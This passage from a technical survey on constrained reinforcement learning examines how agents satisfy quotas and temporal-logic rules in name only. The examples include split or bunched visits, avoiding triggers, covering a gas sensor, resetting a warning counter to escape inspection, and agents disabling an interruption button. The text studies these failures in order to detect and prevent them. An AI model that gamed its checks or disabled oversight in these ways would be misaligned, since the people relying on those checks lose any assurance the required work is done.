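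Even under a policy that meets all the quotas, every run eventually stays on one of the two small islands and spends no time on the other in the long run, so the quotas for both islands hold only on average over runs. The three quotas for an island add up to 40%, so at least 40% of runs must end there. This may be acceptable for an agent that needs only one canoe, but an inspector responsible for both islands would eventually stop checking one of them.

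The agent also visited mainly one of the four log squares on each island. A quota on a group of states lets the agent choose the most convenient state in the group, so a designer who wants visits to all four squares has to set a separate quota for each.

### Meeting a 20% quota without serving it

Suppose a robot should look at the loading dock every fifth step so that it notices faults quickly. The designer requires it to spend 20% of its time there. Under a block schedule, the robot stays for 200 steps and then leaves for 800. Under a split policy, it chooses randomly once at the start, then stays at the dock forever in 20% of runs and never enters it in the other 80%.

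| Policy | Share averaged over runs | Share in a single run | Five-step periods with a visit | Average wait for the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step | 20% | 20% | 100% | 2 steps |
| Block schedule | 20% | 20% | 20.4% | 320 steps |
| Split policy | 20% | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% | none or forever |

All three satisfy the linear program's constraints equally well, but if crossing between the dock and the rest of the building takes time or energy, the worse ones score higher. In 1,000 steps, the robot crosses 400 times if it visits every fifth step, twice under the block schedule, and never after the initial choice under the split policy. The cost-per-credit rule therefore favors bunching the visits, much as an entropy requirement averaged over states favors randomness where it doesn't reduce reward.

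A policy can produce a pattern similar to a block schedule without a clock or memory if it leaves the dock with probability 1/200 at each step inside and returns with probability 1/800 at each step outside. The designer may also want this bunching, for example if an inspection takes 200 uninterrupted steps.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show how a learning algorithm can produce such alternation. In their three-state example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability at every step would be optimal. Their algorithm instead alternates between always staying in a region and always leaving it, and meets the quotas only over time. A region's multiplier rises with the shortfall from its quota, and the agent stays in the region once the multiplier is large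 enough.

How long each phase lasts depends on the algorithm's settings rather than on the quota. With a standard primal-dual method, the policy took about 8,000 further rollouts of ten steps each to switch after the multiplier had passed its threshold. In a larger test of the paper's own algorithm, an agent had quotas of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% for four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met them. Meeting the quotas rules out the split policy in those runs, but the quotas don't limit the time between visits.

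An agent's absences can even keep growing forever without violating a visit quota. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that must spend half its time in each of two loops, while moves between the loops count toward neither. It can meet both quotas only if the share of time spent moving falls to zero, so it must switch less and less often. Almost every run then has exactly the required long-run shares, although the agent's absences from each loop keep getting longer.

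### Excluding policies that split the runs

The split policy is possible only if runs can end up in different closed sets of states, which the agent never leaves once inside. The environment can create these sets, as on the frozen islands, or the policy can, by never using an open door. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example in which an agent moves from its starting state to one of two others, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and stays there. The usual equations for the long-run share of time spent in each state then have infinitely many solutions, because any mixture of the two final states satisfies them.

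Whether splitting the runs matters depends on the purpose. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) distinguishes expectation objectives, which suit the combined behavior of many copies of a system, from satisfaction objectives, which suit individual runs. If 1,000 robots work in the same building at once, it may be fine for 200 of them to stay at the dock, but with only one robot, the dock will probably never be visited.

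One remedy is to require that the agent be able to get from any state it keeps visiting to any other. The strictest program in Atia and colleagues' paper does this within each closed set of the environment by requiring the agent to take every available action there with positive probability. A looser program requires only that the agent keep returning to every state in the set.

The loosest version first solves the linear program, then checks which states and actions the solution uses. If some states in a closed set can't reach the others, the algorithm adds a constraint that forces some movement between them and solves again. If a connected policy that meets the quotas exists, the algorithm always finds one, though it may not be the one with the highest reward.

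These programs still allow runs to end on different islands, since no policy can reconnect islands that the environment separates. Velasquez and colleagues also require a single closed set for the whole problem, so that every run has the same long-run shares. In their example, an agent on a slippery nine-square grid must pick up a tool before entering a dangerous square and spend at least 75% of its time at home. Under their policy, it spends 76% of its time there. Home is in a corner, where pushing against the wall keeps the agent in place 90% of the time. If it always does this, its stays average 10 steps and its absences about 3, so the timing of its visits is reasonable too.

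Chatterjee and colleagues apply the quota separately to each set of states in which runs can settle. For the loading dock, the added constraint would be:

```
Σ x(s,a) over dock states in C  ≥  0.2 · Σ x(s,a) over all states in C      for every such set C
```

If the environment separates the dock from the rest of the building, the split policy fails this test, because the set of states where 80% of runs stay includes no dock states. If the robot can move freely between the two areas, both belong to one set, and the policy must keep each run moving between them. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that such a policy can always be built. They also allow a designer to require the quota in only a certain share of runs, such as 95%. On the frozen islands, requiring every run to meet both islands' quotas would make the program infeasible, and the designer would learn that no single agent can inspect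 both.

Connectedness is a weak guarantee if the agent can make the connection arbitrarily rare. Suppose the robot leaves the dock with probability 1/200,000 per step and returns with probability 1/800,000. The pattern is connected, and the robot spends 20% of its time in the dock in the long run. But if it starts outside and operates for only 10,000 steps, it has about a 99% chance of never entering the dock. In practice, this policy is almost the same as the split policy.

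*Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (2026) plans a single infinite path, a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever, and so avoids averaging over runs. The path must complete a task with rules about the order of events, stay within a cost limit, and keep the visit share within a set tolerance of a target. Because the loop repeats, gaps between visits within it cannot be longer than the loop, but the loop may be much longer than the designer would like.

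### Measuring visits within a window

A more direct remedy for long absences is to measure the share of visits over a short period. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, pick a random point in a long run, look at the next n states, and compute the share of time spent in each. A function Obj scores how bad those shares are:

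```
local badness = E[ Obj(shares within n consecutive states) ]
```

Obj can be the distance from a set of target shares, or it can be 0 when all shares lie within allowed limits and 1 otherwise. In the second case, local badness is the probability that a window violates the limits. For the loading dock, with a minimum share of 20% and a window of five steps, local badness is 0 if the robot visits every fifth step and 0.796 under the block schedule. With a window of 1,000 steps, it is 0 for both schedules. The designer therefore has to base the window's length on the quota's purpose, for example on how long a fault can go unnoticed.

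Their main example is a machine that should run 90% of the time and undergo maintenance 10% of the time, ideally once in every ten steps. A policy without memory can achieve these long-run shares by alternating very long maintenance periods with very long running periods. Even the best such policy meets the target of exactly one maintenance step in only 43% of ten-step windows. A policy that counts nine running steps before each maintenance step meets that target in every window, and one with less memory meets it in about 74%.

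Finding the best policy for a given window is computationally hard even when moves have no random outcomes. For example, visiting each of n locations exactly once in every n steps requires finding a route that passes through all of them and returns to the start, a classic hard problem. Computing local badness exactly is also slow. Klaška and colleagues' evaluation program took about 20 seconds with seven locations and a 28-step window, and reached its 15-minute limit without finishing with eight locations and a 36-step window.

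Their algorithm, LocalSynt, therefore minimizes a quantity that is faster to compute:

```
(1 − β − γ) · badness of the long-run shares
  + β · c₁ · irregularity of return times to each kind of location
  + γ · c₂ · randomness of return times from each location and memory state
```

The constants c₁ and c₂ put the terms on similar scales. The two penalties differ for a machine that always runs for four steps and then has one maintenance step. The return time to running is one step from each of the first three running steps and two steps from the fourth. The β term penalizes this irregularity. The γ term is zero because the return times are not random if the machine's memory stores its place in the cycle, which determines each return time.

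Klaška and colleagues tested this 80/20 split with up to four memory states for running. More memory and small positive penalty weights both improved the results. When the two weights added up to 0.5 or more, some policies became very bad. The worst alternated between running and maintenance at every step, which made return times perfectly regular but gave maintenance 50% of the time instead of 20%.

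In a second experiment, Klaška and colleagues compared LocalSynt's policies with two sensible hand-designed ones for an agent moving around a ring of up to eight locations with different target shares. With four locations, LocalSynt's local badness was 0.105, against 0.171 for the better hand-designed policy. With six locations the scores were 0.080 and 0.140, and with eight they were 0.100 and 0.114. With three locations, one hand-designed policy did slightly better. In most cases, LocalSynt's long-run shares differed from the targets because it traded some long-run accuracy for better results within the window. A designer who needs a strict long-run minimum therefore has to impose it separately.

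The definition also scores a policy by the best closed set it creates, so a policy could score well despite performing badly in another closed set. The agent must therefore start in the good set, or the designer must also require a connected pattern. A window controls only when visits occur, so a robot that reaches the dock every fifth step with its camera off would still score perfectly.

### Several agents on one inspection schedule

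Agents that share a quota can also earn useless credit by visiting the same place together. Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues (2025), in *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents*, consider technicians who must inspect each of several devices with a minimum frequency. If two technicians meet at a device, only one does the work, so they count simultaneous visits once by measuring the share of time when at least one technician is present. Adding up the technicians' individual shares would give double credit when they travel as a pair.

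Coverage then depends heavily on coordination. Suppose two technicians move between two devices, A and B. If they start at different devices and both switch at every step, each device always has a technician. But if each technician sometimes stays at A for another step, however rarely, their positions become independent in the long run. Each can be at B at most half the time, so B has a technician at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time.

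Jonáš and colleagues require the shares to hold in almost every run, which rules out the split policy, but they don't limit how long a location can go unvisited. In one of their examples, two agents go around a circuit of three locations and a passage. The agents stay at each location for n extra steps on the nth round, which lets them cover each location two-thirds of the time and spend almost no time in the passage. The time between visits therefore grows without limit, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' two loops.

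For one agent, a computer can find suitable shares in a reasonable time. Jonáš and colleagues prove that the problem is much harder for two or more agents, and that even calculating the shares that a given set of policies achieves can be hard. Their algorithm considers only policies that use every available move. It adds one agent at a time, keeping the earlier agents' policies fixed and solving a linear program to choose the new agent's policy. On 3,600 randomly generated problems, it needed 10.4 agents on average to meet the quotas, compared with 16.7 when all the agents shared one policy. It needed more agents than the shared policy did in only 85 cases.

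### Minimum shares in bandit problems

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and gradually discovers which gives the highest reward. It usually stops choosing the poor ones. This can be unfair if the arms are people or companies, so some researchers guarantee each arm a minimum share of the choices, or pulls.

*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) requires each arm to have its minimum share of pulls at any time, not only at the end. It measures regret, the reward lost through imperfect learning, in a way that accounts for the quotas. When the paper's algorithm uses UCB1, a standard learning rule, this regret stops growing after enough rounds. An earlier version, *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, defined the quota as a share of all rounds,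 which on its own would allow a learner to leave the guaranteed pulls until the end.

Requiring the minimum share to hold at all times prevents this delay but still allows bunching. If a learner gives an arm the first 200 rounds and none of the next 800, its share of all rounds so far never falls below 20%. The block schedule for the loading dock would also pass this test if the robot began at the dock.

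A fixed timetable prevents visits from bunching. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) reserves some rounds for particular arms and lets the learner choose the arm that seems best in the others. For example, if two arms must each get at least 25% of the rounds, the first round in every block of four can be reserved for one arm and the third for the other, so that each arm is chosen at least once every four rounds.

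A learner could still fill a quota by making the required pulls when they sacrifice little reward or serve no purpose. An online store that guarantees a small supplier 20% of its recommendations might show them mostly at night, when few customers are looking. No published study seems to demonstrate this behavior in a bandit with minimum shares. The standard stochastic model can't show it, because each arm's rewards follow the same distribution in every round, so the expected reward given up by pulling an arm never changes. A test would need a model in which the value of a pull changes over time, and a record of when the learner made its guaranteed pulls as well as how many.

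## Mandatory checks that are never triggered

Some requirements apply only when a particular event occurs, such as a rule that a robot must inspect a machine whenever its alarm sounds. Designers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A standard example is:

```
G (request → F response)
```

In the rule G(request → F response), G means "at every step", F means "at this step or a later one", and the arrow means "if ... then". Whenever a request occurs, a response must occur at the same step or later. An agent that answers every request satisfies the rule, and so does an agent that prevents all requests. The second agent satisfies it vacuously, because no request ever occurs. If answering a request loses 5 units of reward and preventing it loses 1, an agent that maximizes reward will prevent it. Unlike a visit quota, which requires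 some visits, this rule can be satisfied without any responses.

### Vacuity in model checking

The idea of vacuity comes from model checking, in which a program tests whether every possible run of a design, such as a computer chip, satisfies a formula. If a run breaks the formula, the program outputs it as a counterexample. Kupferman and Vardi (2003) point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most such tools give no comparable evidence when the formula holds, although the design or the formula may still contain an error.

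*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits Beatty and Bryant with the first formal definition of vacuity, in 1994. They said an "if p then q" rule suffers from antecedent failure when p can never be true in the design. Beer and colleagues extended the idea to other temporal formulas and showed how to detect the problem efficiently. Kupferman and Vardi then defined vacuity more generally, as when a formula holds but some part of it doesn't affect the result.

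To test a part, one replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the formula again. If the formula still holds, that part doesn't affect the result. In the rule above, replacing the response with "false" turns the formula into "no request ever occurs". Replacing the request with "true" turns it into "responses keep occurring forever". A controller that responds constantly satisfies this second version, so it satisfies the original rule regardless of whether requests occur.

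According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), this test became a standard step in commercial model checkers, but most hand-written checks in AI agent harnesses (the software that runs a language model as an agent) have no equivalent. For example, a harness may accept a program once all its tests pass, and a program with no tests meets that condition.

### Controllers that make their assumptions fail

Synthesis programs construct a controller from a formula instead of checking an existing controller. The formula usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller meets these guarantees". A controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured, and then injures one.

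The paper's formal example assumes that requests keep coming forever, but that no new request comes until the controller has granted the last one. The guarantee is that the controller grants every request at the next step. If the controller never grants anything, the environment must either stop making requests or make a new one before the last is granted. Either way an assumption fails, so the formula holds.

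A widely used class of specifications called GR(1) partly closes this loophole. Some guarantees and assumptions can fail at a definite step. GR(1) requires the controller to keep its guarantees of this kind for as long as the environment keeps its assumptions of this kind. The controller above breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, so it no longer satisfies the specification. But if the guarantee requires only that each request eventually receive a grant, it cannot fail at a definite step, and the controller can again satisfy the specification by refusing all grants.

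This also happens on real hardware. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) assumed that their forklift would eventually leave a station if it drove forward, and that its station sensor would not change while it stood still. The forklift sometimes stopped permanently because the controller drove it forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, never moved it again. This made the first assumption impossible to satisfy. Maoz and Ringert found the cause by labeling each of the controller's transitions with the part of the specification that explained it. The controller had only 80 states at that stage, while their final versions had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

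Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy their specification by making its assumptions false. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The robot must keep returning to two opposite corners, provided the obstacle keeps returning to the other two. The synthesized robot waits until the obstacle leaves its lower corner, moves into that corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can't return there, so the robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

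Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the controller be non-conflicting, meaning that after any sequence of events the environment must still be able to meet its recurring assumptions. Under this requirement, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then continues visiting its corners. A single run is not enough to check the requirement, because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) instead ranks a controller that meets its guarantees whatever the environment does above one that meets them only when the assumptions hold.

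Agents trained to follow social or legal rules can show a similar problem, which *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls norm avoidance. The agent follows the wording of a norm but evades its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) compares this to reward hacking. One way to avoid a norm is to bring about an exception to it, much as the forklift escaped its obligations by making an assumption fail.

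### Two successful paths through FrozenLake

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applies vacuity to policies learned by reinforcement learning. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds an optional activation square, "act", and a reset square. An agent that steps on the first must later visit the second:

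```
rule:           F goal  ∧  G ¬hole  ∧  G (act → F reset)
strengthened:   F goal  ∧  G ¬hole  ∧  G ¬act
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the rule and earn the same reward, so success rate and reward would not distinguish them.

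The second line is the counterfactual test, which checks whether a successful path would still satisfy the rule if resetting were impossible. The only way to comply would then be never to activate. Only the path that avoids the activation square passes, because it never triggers the reset requirement. The other path needed the reset to comply.

A policy can take different paths in different runs, so Bacchiani defines a conditional vacuity score:

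```
V(π) = 1 − Pr[ the reset was needed | the run satisfied the rule ]
```

Suppose 80 of 100 runs satisfy the rule and 20 of those needed the reset. The score is then 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the rule.

The score can mislead on its own because it leaves out failed runs. Suppose 50 of 100 runs avoid the activation square and the other 50 cross it, but only 10 of those go on to reset. There are then 60 successful runs, and the score is 50/60, or about 0.83. The policy triggers the rule half the time and usually breaks it, yet the score makes it look as if it mostly avoids the trigger. The score therefore has to be reported with the success rate, which is 60% here.

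### Could another policy have done otherwise?

A high score may be unavoidable, for example if no path to the goal includes the activation square. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest score of any policy that satisfies the rule with at least a chosen probability. For larger problems this uses a linear program like the one for occupancy measures. The score is a ratio, but the condition that it be at most v is linear once v is fixed:

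```
Pr[ satisfied without needing the reset ]  ≤  v · Pr[ satisfied ]
```

The algorithm tries different values of v and narrows in on the smallest feasible one, the floor. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so a policy can satisfy the rule and need the reset every time. The floor doesn't take reward into account, so a floor of 0 could also come from a policy that loses a lot of reward by performing the check, though in FrozenLake there is no loss.

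To test whether the training method matters, Bacchiani compares each learned policy with others that have nearly the same success rate and reward. A policy's excess vacuity is its score minus the average score of those others. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. The first was the ordinary task reward, which ignores the rule. The second was given only at the end of a run that satisfied the rule, and the third added rewards for progress toward satisfying it.

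| Training reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Rule satisfied at the end | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Rule satisfied, with progress rewards | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Policies rewarded only at the end avoided the trigger more often than comparable policies, and those with progress rewards avoided it less often. Bacchiani proves that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference must arise during learning. One plausible explanation is that an inexperienced agent that activates the trigger will often fail to reset and earn nothing, which makes the path without activation easier to discover. Progress rewards give such an agent more guidance toward the reset.

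### Six regimes

Bacchiani applied the same analysis to other standard problems and to environments published by other researchers, and sorts the results into six regimes.

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the rule differently, depending on the training reward | FrozenLake reset |
| Invariance | The rule plays the same role under every training reward | All taxi policies avoid the maintenance warning |
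| Attenuation | The role varies, but not consistently with the training reward | Either coffee or mail first in an office task |
| Reward/satisfaction tradeoff | The task reward conflicts with the rule | An agent disables its interruption button |
| Learnability or stability split | Only some training rewards reliably lead to a policy that satisfies the rule | Colored squares in a fixed order |
| Specification-ablation hazard | Weakening the rule is not a valid test of its influence | Published task formulas |

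Many of the outside environments had problems more basic than vacuity. In one with an interruption button, 47 of 50 agents trained on the task reward pressed the button that disables interruption, while none of the agents trained on the rule did. In a grid with bombs where the agent had to visit colors in order, training with progress rewards produced a policy that met the requirement in all 28 runs, but the other two rewards produced none, even after a million or more episodes. Results were better in a simulated water tank, where the controller had to stay in a new mode for a minimum time after each switch. Policies trained on this rule almost always satisfied it, with a vacuity score of 0.

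The invariance label is doubtful for the taxi environment. A maintenance warning there obliges the agent to visit a certain location, and every learned policy avoided the warning. Bacchiani accepts uniform behavior as sufficient evidence for the label and advises treating such a result as a property of the environment. But if responding to the warning takes extra steps, any reward-maximizing agent has a reason to avoid it, whatever reward it was trained on. Degenerate fulfillment would then also produce uniform avoidance. Only a high floor would show that the environment left no alternative.

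FrozenLake is the only environment with matched excess, so the evidence that training rewards change vacuity comes from a single small grid. Bacchiani repeated that experiment with a second learning algorithm and with rewards ten times larger and smaller, to check that the result wasn't an accident of the setup. All the environments had to be small enough for exact calculation. In larger ones, the vacuity score could come from sampled runs, but the floor would become an estimate.

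### Weakening the rule and retraining

Bacchiani proves that removing part of a rule, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the rule influenced training. Suppose the strong rule includes the reset requirement and the weak rule leaves it out. Every run that satisfies the strong rule also satisfies the weak one, so a policy that always satisfies the strong rule earns the highest possible reward under both, whether the reward comes only at the end or includes progress rewards.

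In FrozenLake, both eight-move paths are optimal under either rule. Two training runs could produce the same path even if the reset requirement would have mattered to an agent that activated. They could also produce different paths because the learners settled on different, equally good policies.

Bacchiani concludes that a difference between the policies may be no more than tie-breaking, which is a sound warning about a single pair of runs but too strong if the difference persists over many. The FrozenLake experiment compares two rewards with the same optimal policies, and Bacchiani attributes the consistent difference between them to how the agent is trained. A consistent difference after weakening a rule should be interpreted the same way. The theorem shows that the test can miss an effect, and that we can't use theory about optimal policies to predict what the test will find.

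Weakening many published rules is also uninformative because of how they are written. Bacchiani examined 173 specifications from two earlier projects, DeepLTL and Reward Machines, which contain 4,526 places where part of a formula could be altered. In 3,482 of these places, the alteration produced the same formula as an alteration elsewhere, so a change in behavior could not be traced to either part. Another check, which can flag some of the same places, marked 1,297 parts as necessary to the whole formula. Only 631 places, or about 14%, passed all the checks. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures don't show how often agents satisfy them vacuously.

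As a control, Bacchiani trained agents under two new rules, one requiring a visit to the activation square and the other forbidding it. The two groups of 50 policies visited clearly different squares, which shows that the comparison can detect an influence when the rules require different behavior. The control doesn't measure how much the original reset requirement influenced training, because neither new rule isolates that requirement.

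### When avoiding the trigger is the right behavior

A high vacuity score is often a good sign. In one of Bacchiani's environments, an agent that comes near a moving enemy must later get away from it, but an agent that never comes near it is even safer. In another, the rule forbids stepping on decorations, and every policy goes around them at no disadvantage. In both cases the rule's purpose is met, even though by the audit's measure the rule did not constrain the policy.

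Satisfying a rule by never triggering its check is a fault when the check has value of its own. Suppose a counter turns on a machine's warning light after 100 operating hours, and the agent must inspect the machine whenever the light comes on. The designer wants the inspections because parts wear out with use. If the agent can reset the counter by switching the machine off and on at 99 hours, it can keep the light from ever coming on. It then satisfies the rule without inspecting the machine, even though the parts keep wearing out.

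The vacuity score doesn't separate good avoidance from bad. Suppose a robot must close a valve whenever a sensor detects gas. The sensor may stay silent because the pipes are sound, because the robot never brings its sensor near the pipes, or because the robot has covered the sensor. The score is 1 in all three cases. To tell them apart, the designer has to measure what the trigger stands for, here the presence of gas, by some means the robot can't influence.

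### Requiring the trigger to occur

If the check does have value, the designer can add a clause that requires the trigger to occur, which in FrozenLake would be "F act". Every successful run would then cross the activation square and need the reset, so the vacuity score would be 0 for any policy that ever succeeds. However, the clause turns the conditional rule into a participation constraint, which an agent can also meet with little effort.

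For example, suppose the machine with the warning light runs for 1,000 hours. An inspection takes 5 hours of work and also restarts the counter, while restarting the counter by itself takes 0.1 hours. The designer hopes for ten inspections. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Cheapest behavior | Inspections | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the light comes on, an inspection must follow | Restart the counter ten times | 0 | 1 |
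| The light must come on at least once | Leave the light on and inspect once at the end | 1 | 5 |
| The inspection must start within an hour | Inspect once and restart nine times | 1 | 5.9 |
| The agent cannot restart the counter without an inspection | Inspect every 100 hours | 10 | 50 |

In the second row, one late inspection is enough because the rule requires only that an inspection follow at some point. A deadline prevents this delay, but one prompt inspection still satisfies the clause about the light. The vacuity score records only whether a run needed the check at all, so it is 0 in the second and third rows even though nine of the ten intended inspections are missing. The last condition works because it takes control of the trigger away from the agent. But the rule still counts inspections regardless of their quality, so the agent might perform empty ones, like search calls whose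 results it ignores.

Requiring the trigger can also be dangerous. If the robot must close the valve whenever there is gas, adding the requirement that "there must be gas at least once" gives it a reason to cause a leak. When the environment controls a harmful trigger, it is safer to require only that the robot not prevent the sensor from responding. This is similar to the non-conflicting requirement of Majumdar and colleagues, under which the assumptions need only remain possible. Requiring only possibility is weak, though, because an agent could satisfy the requirement while making the trigger extremely unlikely.

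The designer can also create the trigger artificially, for example by sending test signals to the gas sensor at random times. Bacchiani recommends testing the policy before deployment in scenarios that force the trigger, because if a policy has always avoided the trigger, its response is unknown. The agent may also never have learned to respond, so drills are useful during training too. They need to closely resemble real events, because an agent that can recognize a drill could learn to respond to drills and still avoid or ignore real alarms.

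## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks test

Much of the research on constrained reinforcement learning uses a few shared sets of simulated tasks. These benchmarks would mostly fail to reveal an agent that meets a requirement in a useless way, because their constraints only limit how much harm the agent may do. The reward covers everything the agent is supposed to do.

### Caps on cost in Safety Gym

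The Safety Gym suite measures progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they learn (OpenAI, *Safety Gym*, 2019). *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its design and the first results. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box from place to place. It may be a simple sliding robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects surround it, in a new layout each episode.

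The cost is 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limit the expected total cost per episode to 25, or 2.5% of steps. They report the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training.

Their rules for comparing agents rank any agent that exceeds the limit below any agent that stays within it. Of two agents within the limit, one beats the other only if it is better on reward or training cost and no worse on the other. A robot that never moves would therefore rank above one that reaches every goal at a cost of 26. Even a useful robot within the limit would not beat the motionless one if its training cost was higher.

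The results for Doggo come close to this. The table gives the reward and the cost above the limit, each as a multiple of its value for unconstrained PPO. The two Lagrangian methods adjust a multiplier during training, and CPO is the method of Achiam and colleagues.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.02 |
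| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two methods that roughly kept to the limit earned almost no reward. These averages don't show whether the robots stood still or wandered, because the reward is for progress toward a goal.

Inaction differs from degenerate fulfillment of a minimum requirement because a robot that stands still serves the constraint's purpose, avoiding collisions, and fails only at the task. Standing still is also a poor solution to the constrained problem whenever a careful robot could earn more reward, whereas the sham check was the best solution. The simulator calculates costs from what actually happens in the simulation, so there is no faulty sensor to exploit. A method could therefore score perfectly on Safety Gym and still produce only sham checks under a minimum requirement.

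Ray and colleagues discuss the objection, later raised by Laidlaw and colleagues, that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying behavior. They reply that it helps to put what an agent should do into the reward and what it shouldn't do into the constraints. A rule against hitting people, for example, applies to any task. This reply is less convincing for minimum requirements, which put something the agent should do among the constraints. If an agent must inspect machines, for example, what counts as a real inspection depends on the machine.

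### Agents that stay safe by achieving little

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) succeeds Safety Gym and adds more robots, camera input, multi-agent tasks, and tasks with speed limits. It reports reward divided by the reward of unconstrained PPO, and cost divided by the cost limit, which is again 25. Its results table distinguishes methods that meet the limit from those that don't, and highlights the best compliant method.

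When Doggo had to walk to a series of goals, two methods had a reward of 0.00 and a cost of 0.00, which counts as compliance in the table. CPO earned a reward of 0.30 on the same task with half the permitted cost, so it was possible to earn some reward within the constraint. Readers have to check both the reward and cost columns to see that the two methods complied without achieving anything.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small island without entering the water, which brought a penalty and ended the episode. The agent became overcautious because early failures had made every square seem dangerous. It learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its input, the agent learned to reach the goal.

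That agent had a penalty, but agents with constraints had similar trouble. In a driving simulator with a cost limit of 1, CPO succeeded in only 9% of episodes. When Mani and colleagues gave it a learned prediction of how soon it might reach an unsafe state, its success rate rose to 47%, though this varied widely between runs. The total cost during training also fell, from about 2,700 to 2,000, so much of the agent's original caution had not made it safer.

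The limit of 25 is still in use, for example in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that this limit makes no sense when a single violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit to zero and compare SB-TRPO with ten other methods. They report the share of episodes without any violation, and a "safe reward" that counts an episode with a violation as zero. The table compares three of the methods on three tasks: a car circling within boundaries, a car driving to goals, and a one-legged robot hopping below a speed limit.

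| Method | Circle, safe reward | Circle, safe episodes | Goals, safe reward | Goals, safe episodes | Hopper, safe reward | Hopper, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.4 | 66% | 860 | 100% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −0.73 | 82% | 880 | 100% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 97% | −1.9 | 89% | 4.2 | 100% |

C-TRPO's hopper was perfectly safe but earned only about 0.5% of the reward the other two did. In the goal task, CPO and C-TRPO were safer than SB-TRPO but had negative rewards. The car loses reward when it moves away from a goal, so these cars did worse than if they had stood still, perhaps because they backed away from hazards. SB-TRPO made some progress, but a third of its episodes included a violation. The harder tasks therefore remain unsolved under a zero limit.

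Wagner and colleagues explain CPO's caution with a two-state example. One action in the first state leads to the second state, where the agent can choose between a safe action that earns a reward and an unsafe one. While CPO's policy violates the constraint, its updates ignore reward and reduce cost as fast as possible. Entering the second state less often reduces cost, and they prove that the probability of entering it can never rise. If the agent starts out entering it 10% of the time, it can never earn more than a tenth of the available reward. The agent learns to avoid the second state instead of acting safely in it, much like an agent that satisfies a rule vacuously. SB-TRPO requires each update to make only 75% of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward.

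Their results table also includes rules to avoid rewarding inaction. A method can have the best safety score only if its safe reward is positive, and the best safe reward only if at least half its episodes are safe. C-TRPO's hopper, with a reward of 4.2, would still qualify, but it is grayed out under a second rule because another method does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. A fixed threshold for usefulness therefore works poorly unless it is based on how much reward is achievable.

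### Required behavior rates in video games

Video-game designers often want a character to do some things as well as avoid others. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets a designer set how often each named behavior should occur. In one task, the character has to reach a goal in a small arena while facing a marker at least 90% of the time and staying on the ground at least 60% of the time. It may spend at most 1% of its time in lava, above a speed limit, or low on energy.

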